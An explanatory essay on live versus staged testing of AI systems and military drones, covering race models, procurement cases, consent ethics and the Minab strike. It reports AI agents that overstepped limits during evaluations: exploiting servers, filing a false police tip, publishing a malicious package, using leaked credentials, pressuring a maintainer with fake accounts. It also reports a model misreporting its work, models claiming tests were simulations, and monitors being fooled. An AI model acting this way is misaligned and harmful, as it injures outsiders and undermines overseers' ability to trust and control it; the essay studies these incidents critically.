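Testers can remove many of the clues that a model is being tested by letting it use the real internet, but its mistakes can then affect outsiders. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described four kinds of action that Claude had taken on real websites. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

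In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). The tip was marked as spam. Police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal impact, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Outsiders cannot easily check the impact because the company withholds the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing their vulnerabilities.

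Some earlier incidents were more serious. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left an evaluation connected to the internet, although the prompts told the models they had no access. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. According to Anthropic, fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a real security company's database.

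UK AISI, by contrast, had deliberately allowed internet access in its cybersecurity tests. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says this caused no real-world harm. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests.

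According to the independent evaluator METR (2026), OpenAI had a similar problem in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says its frontier training now runs without live internet access.

In the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 was acting in a real environment but repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later reran parts of the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often but generally kept going, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

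It is risky to dismiss bad behaviour in a simulation as a false alarm. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the UK AISI test in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked people even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the victims as simulated.

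Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret. In its own simulated version of the incidents, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

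### Copies of real websites

Testers can give a model copies of websites instead of the originals. In *Mage-VL-Cowork*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) build such copies by capturing the structure, styling and images of real pages, then filling a database mostly with real material, such as posts from Stack Exchange and maps from OpenStreetMap. Each run changes only a working copy of the database, which the software restores before the next run, so a false tip sent to a copied police website would disappear.

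However, test copies of websites are usually tidier than the originals. *WebForge* (2026) adds pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays, which some older test websites omit. *TimeWarp* (2026) makes several versions of the same site because fixed copies don't reflect how the web changes. These differences may greatly affect test results. According to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), later studies on live websites found that agents completed far fewer tasks than earlier results had suggested. Some agents may have failed because websites blocked them, rather than because they lacked ability.

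A model's success at a task on a copy is also weak evidence of whether it thinks the copy is real. In Anthropic's simulated internet, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of the runs in which it did severe harm. In the other 24%, it took the computers to be real but the people to be bots or actors. Anthropic suspects that Mythos 5 may have recognized the simulation because an AI had written the messages from the supposed humans. But Mythos 5 also described the real internet as simulated, so its remarks are a poor measure of a simulation's realism unless testers know how often it makes the same remarks about real websites.

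### Replayed records of real use

Replaying real conversations avoids much of this problem. Williams and colleagues took users' chats with an older OpenAI model, removed identifying details, and cut each chat off after a user message. The new model then wrote the next reply, which no user received, as in shadow mode.

The researchers used GPT-5.2 to judge which records came from tests. It classified only 5.38% of real chats as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of traditional tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. On this and two other measures of test awareness, the rate for replays was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use.

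They then checked whether replays could forecast bad behaviour after release. Across several GPT-5 releases, when the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the replays correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. Forecasts of the exact rate were less reliable. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the real service, which engineers may be able to correct.

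Predictions from the replays were only slightly more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. They were more accurate in 11 of 20 categories overall, and in eight of the 11 categories where the rate had changed substantially. The replays are therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is also when a developer most needs a warning.

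Replaying recorded conversations has two limits that matter especially for dangerous work. First, a million replays have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. Second, when a model uses tools, its actions change what happens next. If the old model read a file and the new one tries to delete it, the record doesn't show how the system would respond to the deletion. Running the new model on the real system would risk the harm the test is meant to prevent.

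OpenAI's researchers had another AI model invent the missing responses, using records of its employees' coding sessions. A third model then tried to identify the real session in each pair of one real and one simulated session. At first it chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. When the response-writing model could also consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, the error rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. This is strong evidence that a replay can look real to a model, at least for work that resembles the recorded sessions. To use this method, a military planner would need records of real operations, and those might not resemble a new kind of war.

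AI companies hold most records of real use, so independent reviewers have less data. Forecasts by Williams and colleagues were off by an average factor of 2.44 when they used public chats from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. A reviewer could use the public chats to find large problems, but would need the company's records for a closer estimate.

### Limited release with monitoring

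The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, argues in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* for limited releases, in which a small group uses the model for real work while the developer watches for trouble. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use, but the most concerning behaviours emerged only afterwards, when staff were using the model under monitoring.

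A developer can reduce the risk to the first users by rejecting poor versions in simulation. Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026), in *Screen Before You Serve*, measured how well this worked for a customer-service agent at the bank Nubank. They had AI-generated customers talk to each version, with simulated tools in place of the bank's systems. For four versions that Nubank had released, they compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones and found that the versions' average scores in simulation correlated highly with those in real use. With only four versions, however, a simulator that scored versions at random would still rank them perfectly one time in 24.

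The bank then used simulation to choose a new model and tried it on real customers alongside the old one. The share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a human rose by 8.82 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction. The model chosen in simulation was therefore also better in use. However, a bank-card agent's mistakes are usually easy to correct. Agents that plan strikes or break into computer networks need to meet stricter conditions before anyone uses them for real work, even in a small release.

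Monitoring also has to work quickly. One of Anthropic's incidents happened in January 2026, but the company discovered it only in August, after an earlier search of 141,000 transcripts had missed it. Anthropic also found that new monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the PyPI attack, because they too treated Mythos 5's claims about a simulation as true. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a different monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before they run. In the company's tests, its live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in these incidents.

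## Whether competition forces developers to test live

People who defend the early use of AI often say that competition leaves developers no choice, because a developer that stops to test will lose to one that doesn't. If they are right, better simulators and longer silent trials will change little, since nobody will have time to use them. But "competition" can mean rivalry between states, rivalry between companies that want the same contract, or an army's urgent need for equipment, and each shortens testing in a different way.

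### Where the pressure comes from

A government that fears a rival will field a weapon first can loosen the rules for all its developers. Hegseth's January 2026 memo, for example, created a board that can waive testing requirements. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, describe a similar pattern in civilian policy. President Trump rescinded an order that had required AI companies to report basic safety information, and the White House later published an action plan, "Winning the Race", that called for cutting "red tape".

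Companies shorten tests to show a buyer something before a rival does, or to keep a promise to investors. In Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a ‘feature, not a bug’ for Stark*, an account of a British Army exercise in Kenya, several investors said that some backers push for huge funding rounds, which encourage founders to promise more than they can deliver. A founder who has promised a working drone by autumn, for example, has a reason to skip the last month of range trials.

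Some of the pressure on companies to test live comes from a shortage of test ranges rather than from rivals. Resilience Media reports that airspace in Britain and the rest of Europe is largely closed to drone tests because of the risk to people nearby. A startup therefore has to wait for an invitation from a defence ministry with a remote range, or send its drones to Ukraine. More test ranges would relieve this pressure even if companies competed just as hard.

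An army that needs equipment now may cut tests even if it has only one supplier. The need can be real, as the earlier calculations on delay showed, but new equipment should be compared with what soldiers already have. Ukrainian soldiers told Resilience Media that they sometimes choose between technology they know to be 80% effective and something new that might be better. Suppose a new drone is equally likely to work on 95% of flights or on 40%. Switching immediately would lower the expected success rate from 80% to 67.5%, while testing first would let the unit keep the old drone if the new one is worse.

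### A contract that rewards skipping tests

Suppose two companies compete for a drone contract worth 100. If both stage their tests, or both skip them, each has a 50% chance of winning. A company that alone skips its tests reaches the buyer first and has a 90% chance. Skipping also carries an expected loss, *L*, which is what the company can expect to pay on average for later failures and penalties. The table gives a company's average gain:

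| | Rival stages its tests | Rival skips its tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Company stages its tests** | 50 | 10 |
| **Company skips its tests** | 90 − *L* | 50 − *L* |

In either column, skipping changes the company's gain by 40 − *L*, so whatever the rival does, skipping is better if *L* is below 40 and worse if *L* is above 40. If *L* is 20, both companies skip and each gains 30 on average, although each would have gained 50 if both had staged their tests. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A company cannot escape it by staging its tests alone, because it would then gain only 10.

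The threshold of 40 depends on how the buyer chooses. If the only company to skip its tests wins with probability *w*, it gains by skipping only when *L* is less than 100*w* − 50. A buyer who examines test results closely might cut *w* from 90% to 60%, and any expected loss above 10 would then deter skipping. If speed gives no advantage, *w* is 50% and any expected loss is enough.

The example leaves out the people a faulty drone injures, since *L* includes only what the company pays. A company that expects to cause damage worth 200 and pay for only 20 of it would still skip the tests. The example also leaves out the lives that a working drone would save by arriving sooner. If staged tests cost 15, the threshold rises from 40 to 55.

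Companies also differ in what they can lose. An established manufacturer that expects to bid for ten more contracts may worry about its reputation. A startup that will close if it loses this contract has little reputation to protect. If its assets are worth 30, no court can make it pay more than that.

### A race with more competitors

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race between any number of teams to build the first very powerful AI. They say the model also applies to other contests in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

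Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*. Each then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

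The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But the team would have won one race in *n* anyway, and those wins now carry an extra risk of *ε*. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

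If *μ*/(*en*) is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), which rises with the number of teams. A team in a crowded race seldom wins, so it loses little by making its rare wins more dangerous.

Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* set to 2, so that the range of capability is twice as large as the most a team could gain by dropping all precautions, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

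| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes competition more dangerous because teams can judge when recklessness is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate. When every team's capability is public, a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead, although one with a long lead can be careful.

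Both patterns have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, extra teams make the race safer, because a weak and reckless team is unlikely to beat many others. With *μ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3% to about 1%. When capability and enmity are both low, the race can be safer if everyone's capability is public than if teams know only their own.

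The model has one winner, one round and no buyer or regulator. It understates the danger with drones in one respect, because its teams cut safety even though they suffer the full harm of a disaster, while a drone maker's mistakes mostly injure other people. It also overstates the pressure to win, because an army can buy from several suppliers and the company that finishes second may still get a contract. The model is useful for understanding how a race can erode safety, but its percentages can't be applied to a real market.

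### Scharre's argument about cutting tests

Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that there is no AI arms race because military spending on AI is too small. In 2025 he put it at barely 1% of the Pentagon's budget. He worries that the perception of a race will lead rivals to cut corners on testing and deploy unsafe systems.

A government cannot watch its rival's secret trials, so it has to guess how careful the rival is being. If it believes the rival is rushing, it may shorten its own trials, and the rival may notice and do the same. Both can end up with unreliable weapons even if the original belief was false. Scharre's argument also weakens the usual excuse for haste, because an army that fields a targeting module first gains nothing if the module fails in its first battle. Even a government trying hard to stay ahead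 therefore has good reason to test.

Others disagree about whether speed is the problem. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects essays on artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most intellectual work. In one, Miles Brundage warns that rapid development is already driving companies to cut corners. In another, Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make relations more stable, because much of the danger comes from the long period of uncertainty before such AI arrives, when rivals may misjudge each other. Her argument is hard to apply to drones, where the uncertainty never ends because each new jammer or camouflage net renews it.

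*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* treats the supposed race more as a pretext. It accuses AI companies and some safety organisations of "safety revisionism", which means replacing established safety methods with ill-defined alternatives that make it easier to adopt military AI. If that is even partly true, a developer's statement that competition forced it to hurry is poor evidence that it had no choice. The way buyers and developers respond to a bad test is better evidence.

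### Germany's attack drones

In October 2025 the Virtus, an attack drone made by the Berlin startup Stark, missed its target on all four attempts in British and German trials, according to DroneXL's *Peter Thiel-backed Stark Defence fails all four strikes* (2025). On one attempt the drone lost control and crashed into woodland, The Spectator Australia reports. Helsing's HX-2 hit its target on all 17 launches at Munster. Within days, the press reported that Germany planned to give Stark, Helsing and the established arms maker Rheinmetall about €300 million each, according to DroneXL's *Germany Awards $950M Drone Contract Despite Disastrous Test Results* (2025).

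The awards went ahead on 25 February 2026, when the German parliament's budget committee approved contracts worth €268 million each for Stark and Helsing. Defense News' *Once reluctant, Germany goes big on one-way attack drones* (2026) quotes committee member Andreas Schwarz as saying, "We want to treat everybody equally." The initial contracts provide for 4,300 of Helsing's HX-2s but only 2,200 of Stark's Virtuses, according to Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement*. Rheinmetall signed its own contract on 22 April, with a first order of about €300 million (Rheinmetall, 2026).

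So Stark did not lose its contract over a run of public failures. This is weaker evidence that haste outweighs test results than it seems, because four misses don't prove that a drone is useless. A drone with a true hit rate of 50% would miss all four times in about one of every 16 sets of four attempts. Stark also had four months to make repairs before the vote. STARK (2026) says the Virtus demonstrated its accuracy and reliability in extensive joint tests with the German armed forces, but gives no figures.

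Parliament also reduced what the companies could earn before they had qualified. It cut the ceiling for the two deals from €4.3 billion to €2 billion, or €1 billion each, according to DroneXL (2026). Stark's ceiling had been €2.86 billion and Helsing's €1.46 billion. Parliament must approve any further orders, and the government can withdraw if a manufacturer fails to qualify. The defence ministry said it hired three manufacturers partly in case one never reached full production, according to *Rheinmetall Likely to Receive German Army’s Euro 2.4 Billion Loitering Munitions Contract* (2026). Having three also makes the threat to withdraw more believable, because the army would still have two suppliers.

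The Virtus passed its live-warhead trials at the end of August 2026, according to Großwald, more than two months before the HX-2. Like the HX-2, it still had to complete its qualification.

Germany has hurried mainly by overlapping stages. CPM Defence Network's *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026), a statement from the German military, explains that the contracts let development, testing, qualification and preparation for use run partly in parallel. The military says this overlap saves time without giving up the required proof of safety and performance. It planned to receive its first drones before the end of 2026 so that soldiers could begin training.

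This is very different from using combat to find out whether the drones work, but the overlap could make the final decision harder. The first drones are for a brigade in Lithuania that is due to be fully operational by the end of 2027. If a drone fails late in its qualification, soldiers will already have trained on it and commanders will have planned around it. Officials may then be tempted to lower the pass mark. Nobody will know how strictly Germany will enforce its conditions until a manufacturer fails to meet one.

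### Buyers who withhold money

Rivalry between states puts pressure on the US Navy's drone-boat programme. US military leaders want swarms of drones that could hinder a Chinese advance across the Taiwan Strait, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. By August 2025, the Navy had invested $160 million in one manufacturer, BlackSea, AL24 News reports.

After two drone boats collided in a Navy test off California that summer, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which provides some of the boats' control software, according to The Independent. So a buyer in a hurry to prepare for a war with China was still willing to pause a supplier's contract. The case is weaker evidence that haste caused the accident, because a person with direct knowledge blamed software failures and human error, which also occur in programmes with plenty of time.

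Ukraine needed drones more urgently than Germany or the US Navy, yet it reportedly paused further orders of the HX-2 after poor results at the front. Urgency doesn't prevent a buyer from punishing failure. But Ukraine found a reason to pause only after soldiers had used the drone in combat, while Germany makes companies pass range trials before it places large orders.

### The model OpenAI did not release

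In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled a planned release in one of the fastest-moving markets in technology. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra that month and two more GPT-6 models only a week before the cancellation. GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

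In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reports that the abandoned model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it had become worse in two ways: it was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. Zeff calls the decision a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety.

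The decision refutes the claim that competition always forces a company to release what it has built. OpenAI found the faults in internal tests and accepted a delay while its rivals kept working. The decision is weaker evidence of what a company would do under greater pressure. OpenAI already had a recent model on sale, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision set it back weeks rather than years. A startup with a single product would have found it harder to wait.

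OpenAI probably also expected to lose more from a failure than it would have a year earlier. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Zeff describes a summer of reports about misbehaving AI across the industry. Another serious incident could have brought lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers. In the two-company example, such incidents raise *L*, and a company whose *L* rises above 40 will choose to test without being ordered to. But waiting for accidents to raise *L* means that outsiders are harmed before the company starts testing.

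### Raising the cost of skipping tests

Legal liability raises *L* only if a court can connect the harm to the company. Suppose skipping tests leaves a 30% chance of a serious fault, and investigators trace half of such faults to the manufacturer. The expected loss would then exceed 40 only if damages exceeded 267, more than two and a half times the value of the contract. A startup could not pay that much, so a buyer might require it to carry insurance. The insurer would have a reason to ask for test results because it would have to pay for failures. Liability is even less effective in war, because the victims of a mistaken strike can seldom sue.

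Disclosing test results makes failures more damaging to a company because buyers learn about them, but it can also penalise the wrong companies. One person close to the drone industry told Resilience Media that an established manufacturer might have the same problems as Stark, but would find and fix them privately at its own test centre. If only public failures count against a company, it will avoid public trials. A buyer could instead require every bidder to submit all its trial results, including the number of attempts, the software version and the repairs made after each failure. A company with many early failures and a good final record would then look better than one with three perfect demonstrations.

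In the race model, teams that know each other's capabilities often take more risks, which is a reason for caution about disclosure. Buyers can avoid much of this problem by examining test results in confidence, which also keeps the results from the enemy. Regulators could publish safety failures while leaving out how close each company is to its next product.

Tying contracts to trials raises *L* and also removes much of the reward for arriving first. Suppose the buyer still favours the company that skips its tests, but pays only after an independent trial, and offers the contract to the other company if the favourite fails. Staged drones always pass and unstaged ones pass half the time. If only one company skips staging, it now gains 45 on average, less than the 50 it would get by staging. If its rival skips, a company gains 55 on average by staging and only 37.5 by skipping too. Staging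 is then the better choice even if *L* is zero. This works only if the trial includes the failures that matter, so if the trial had no buses, a company would benefit from ignoring them.

Rivals could also all agree to stage their tests. In the example, both companies would be better off, but each would still gain by cheating while *L* is below 40, so the agreement would need inspections and penalties. Competition law may also forbid companies to agree on how fast they bring products to market. A buyer can achieve much the same result by requiring identical trials from every bidder.

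No buyer can do this for rival states. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects, but military secrecy makes all three difficult. Even so, a state can test its own weapons properly without its rival's consent, and doing so keeps it from sending soldiers into battle with drones that don't work.

Penalties on companies do little to ease the pressure on an army under attack, which may prefer a drone that might not work to no drone at all. The army needs faster tests, which means keeping a test range, a few jammers and an experienced crew ready for each new drone.

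## Who is exposed to live tests and whether they agreed

A commander who sends an unproven drone into action takes a risk on behalf of everyone beneath it. Critics of live testing object that these people never agreed to take part. Their argument has three premises:

1. Live testing of an unproven system is an experiment.
2. An experiment that endangers people needs either their consent or the approval of an independent reviewer.
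3. Bystanders at live tests have usually had neither.

If all three are true, most live tests of safety-critical AI have been wrong, including those in which nobody was hurt.

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, treats a technology as experimental when people have too little experience of operating it to judge its risks and benefits from that experience. A vehicle-recognition module that has seen only recorded images fits this description on its first combat flight. If engineers collect data from the flight and use it to change the next version, the flight is an experiment as well as a mission, even if its purpose is to destroy a tank and any learning is incidental.

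The second premise comes from medicine. The Nuremberg Code, which American judges wrote in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors, made voluntary consent essential to experiments on people, and later rules added review by ethics committees. Medical researchers normally need both, but the premise requires only one, because a company testing a car cannot get consent from every pedestrian. The premise is plausible only for risks that are well above those of everyday life or that nobody has measured, since even a baker who buys a new delivery van puts pedestrians at some risk without asking them.

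The third premise has exceptions. Pedestrians in San Francisco never agreed to share the streets with driverless cars, but state officials had to approve the tests. The people who received false reports and malicious code from AI models under test had no such protection.

### Three replies

One reply is that all new technology is partly experimental, so if every experiment required consent, nobody could build anything new. *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook, grants that even a new bridge is an experiment to some degree.

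The chapter itself concludes that engineering experiments need strict controls, as medical ones do. How strict they are can depend on how much engineers already know. Bridge designers can calculate loads from well-tested theory and know roughly how far to trust the calculation. Engineers have no such theory for most learned models, so they learn less from the same number of successful trials. The reply therefore refutes a rule that treats every new product alike, but not one that gets stricter as engineers know less and the possible harm grows.

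The reply that delay also kills is much stronger, and medical regulators accept a version of it. Since 1996, US drug regulations have allowed some trials on emergency patients who cannot consent, such as people unconscious after a cardiac arrest. The patient's life must be in danger, existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and the patient must stand to benefit directly. The rules also require more independent review than for trials with consent. Researchers must consult the community where the trial will take place, announce it publicly, and get approval from an independent board.

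The requirement of direct benefit is the hardest for a weapon to meet. The system described earlier is equally likely to save ten lives a month or cause five deaths a month, so immediate use saves 2.5 lives a month on average. But if the people it saves are soldiers and the people it kills are bystanders, then on average the soldiers gain five lives a month and the bystanders lose 2.5. Immediate use would still save lives overall, but it would put bystanders at risk to protect soldiers.

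Restricting how a system is used can save more lives overall and distribute the benefits and harms more fairly. Suppose the army uses the system only where few civilians remain, which keeps 70% of the benefit to soldiers and avoids 80% of the bystander deaths. The system then saves 3.5 soldiers' lives a month and causes 0.5 bystander deaths, so the net saving rises to three lives a month.

How unfair the exchange is also depends on the war. Ukrainians living near the front are at risk when their own army's drones fail, but they also gain if those drones stop Russian artillery, and their government approved the testing programme. People in a foreign city under attack may gain nothing from the attacker developing better drones, and they cannot vote out the attacker's government.

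Soldiers accept danger from the enemy, as defenders of live testing point out, but this does not mean that they have agreed to depend on equipment that nobody has checked for faults. Conscripts did not even choose to serve. During the Gulf War of 1990–91, US regulators let the Pentagon give troops pyridostigmine bromide, a drug meant to protect them against nerve gas, without the consent that its unapproved use would normally have required. The controversy led Congress to pass a law in 1998 that lets only the president grant such waivers. American law therefore does not treat enlistment as consent to take an experimental drug.

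An army can tell a crew that a new software version is unproven, which faults to look for, and how to go back to the old one. If the crew then chooses the new version, the argument that they agreed to the risk has some force, but it doesn't apply to a bus driver on the road below.

### Van de Poel's conditions

Individual consent works badly for technologies that affect everyone nearby. Van de Poel proposes sixteen conditions for acceptable experiments with technology, which he derives from four principles of medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting people, and justice.

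Seven of the conditions concern learning and preventing harm. There should be no other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits. The people in charge should monitor the experiment, be able and willing to change or stop it, contain the risks as far as reasonable, and scale it up deliberately. They should also avoid becoming locked into the technology or weakening society's ability to recover from shocks.

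Two more requirements are a reasonable expectation of benefit to society and a clear division of responsibility. Four others replace signed consent forms: the people exposed should be informed, they should be able to influence the experiment, they should be able to withdraw from it, and a body with democratic legitimacy should approve it. The last three are that vulnerable people are protected, that risks and benefits are distributed fairly, and that any harm can be reversed or, if it can't, is compensated.

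The condition about other ways of learning does the most to settle the dispute between live and staged testing. An army may have no way except combat to find out how its module copes with a Russian jammer it has never captured. But if it wants to know whether the module confuses buses with armoured vehicles, it can test this on photographs of buses. If it skips that test and learns the answer from a strike, it fails the condition, however urgent the war is.

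Other conditions fit combat poorly. A farmer near the front cannot withdraw from an experiment without leaving the farm, and an army that told him when the drones would arrive would also tell the enemy. Van de Poel's wording also leaves a lot to judgement, since a general and a farmer may disagree about how far it is "reasonable" to contain a risk. The conditions are more useful as questions that someone outside the programme must answer in writing before a trial than as a test that developers apply to themselves.

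### Drone boats in shared waters

Trials far from any war can also endanger people who don't know about them. For example, an autonomous craft that a navy is testing in a busy harbour could hit a rower.

Suppose the test team had switched off the craft's collision avoidance for the test, cut the crew from three to two, and left the controls to an intern who was not approved to operate it. Suppose also that nobody had announced the test site, so rowers had no warning to stay away, and that no regulator had assessed the risks.

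None of these failures would necessarily cause an accident on its own. Engineers may have good reasons to switch off collision avoidance, for example to see how a boat handles without the software correcting its course. But somebody then has to watch for collisions and steer clear of them, and the team had made this harder by reducing the crew and leaving an unapproved person at the controls. Rowers face backwards, so it is hard for them to see a craft in their path.

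Losing several safeguards at once greatly increases the risk of an accident. Suppose a test boat has four: collision-avoidance software, a lookout, a qualified operator, and a public warning that keeps rowers away. If each fails one time in ten, independently of the others, all four fail together once in 10,000 dangerous situations, but if three are missing, the remaining one fails once in ten. Real safeguards are less independent, because a team in a hurry may weaken all of them at once.

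Closing the water to other boats would have been the surest way to prevent the collision, because it would have kept rowers out of the craft's path whatever its software and crew did. A public announcement would have been weaker, since some rowers would not have read it. Collision avoidance might have stopped the craft, but the software would first have had to detect a rowing boat, which is low and narrow. A third crew member would have helped only if that person was watching the water.

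The simplest safeguard would have been a rule that cancelled the test unless three people were present and an approved operator was at the controls. The team could have checked both conditions before leaving the dock. A risk assessment could have led to both the rule and the closure, but only if the reviewer could refuse permission and someone checked that the crew obeyed.

The example also shows that the difference between a test range and a live operation depends on who can enter the area. The craft was on trial, but the rower was as exposed as a bystander would be during real use. A legal review of a new weapon under Article 36 would not have protected the rower either, because it determines whether international law permits the weapon, not whether a particular harbour is a safe place to test it.

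US Navy tests of drone boats led to two accidents in the summer of 2025. On 23 June, a drone boat under tow in Channel Islands Harbor, California, suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. Rescuers pulled the support boat's captain from the water, and he declined medical attention. According to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a preliminary investigation found that an "inadvertent command" had started the drone boat's engine. The Navy did not say whether the command came from a person or a malfunction. It stopped the exercise and added safety procedures.

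The other was the July collision, in which one drone boat stalled and another hit it and vaulted over its deck. Reuters reports that a person with direct knowledge attributed both accidents partly to communication failures between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software. The captain in the June accident was taking part in the test and could have known about the risks of towing a drone boat, but he could not meaningfully consent to a fault that nobody had told him about. A physical switch that kept the engine off during towing would have protected him better than a consent form.

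### What is known about AI and the Minab school

In combat, consent offers civilians almost no protection, because an army does not ask people near a target for permission even when its weapons are proven. The law of war requires attackers to take feasible precautions to verify their targets. An army that has never measured how often its targeting system is wrong will find it hard to show that it took those precautions. Independent checks before use therefore matter more for civilians in war than for almost anyone else.

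The deadliest case in the debate about AI targeting is the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US operation Epic Fury. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the strike killed over 170 people, mostly students. In early March, US military investigators preliminarily concluded that the United States was responsible and had relied on outdated targeting data, according to New York Times reporting cited in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). According to a letter from Democratic senators, published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand, investigators reportedly also found several failures, including overlooked 2019 remarks by an intelligence analyst, and concluded that a US Tomahawk missile had hit the school.

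Klare reports that, according to senior officials, American forces in the campaign relied on the Maven Smart System, an AI system that combines data from many sources, to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. But this does not show that Maven proposed the school as a target. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who blamed the people who compile and check target lists. They thought the Revolutionary Guard compound around the school had probably been on a list the US military had built up over decades. They did not know whether anyone had asked for a computer-vision check of recent satellite images, which might have revealed new walls and a separate entrance.

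That account appeared less than three weeks after the strike and is not an official finding. Anthropic's models supply some of the data in Maven, but the company's chief executive said he did not know whether or how its software had been used to select targets in Iran, according to Amnesty International USA.

The public evidence shows that AI played a large part in the campaign, and it points to old data and human error as causes of this strike. It does not show that AI selected the school, that AI should have caught the mistake but missed it, or that the strike was a test. On present evidence, the people killed at Minab cannot be counted as victims of live AI testing.

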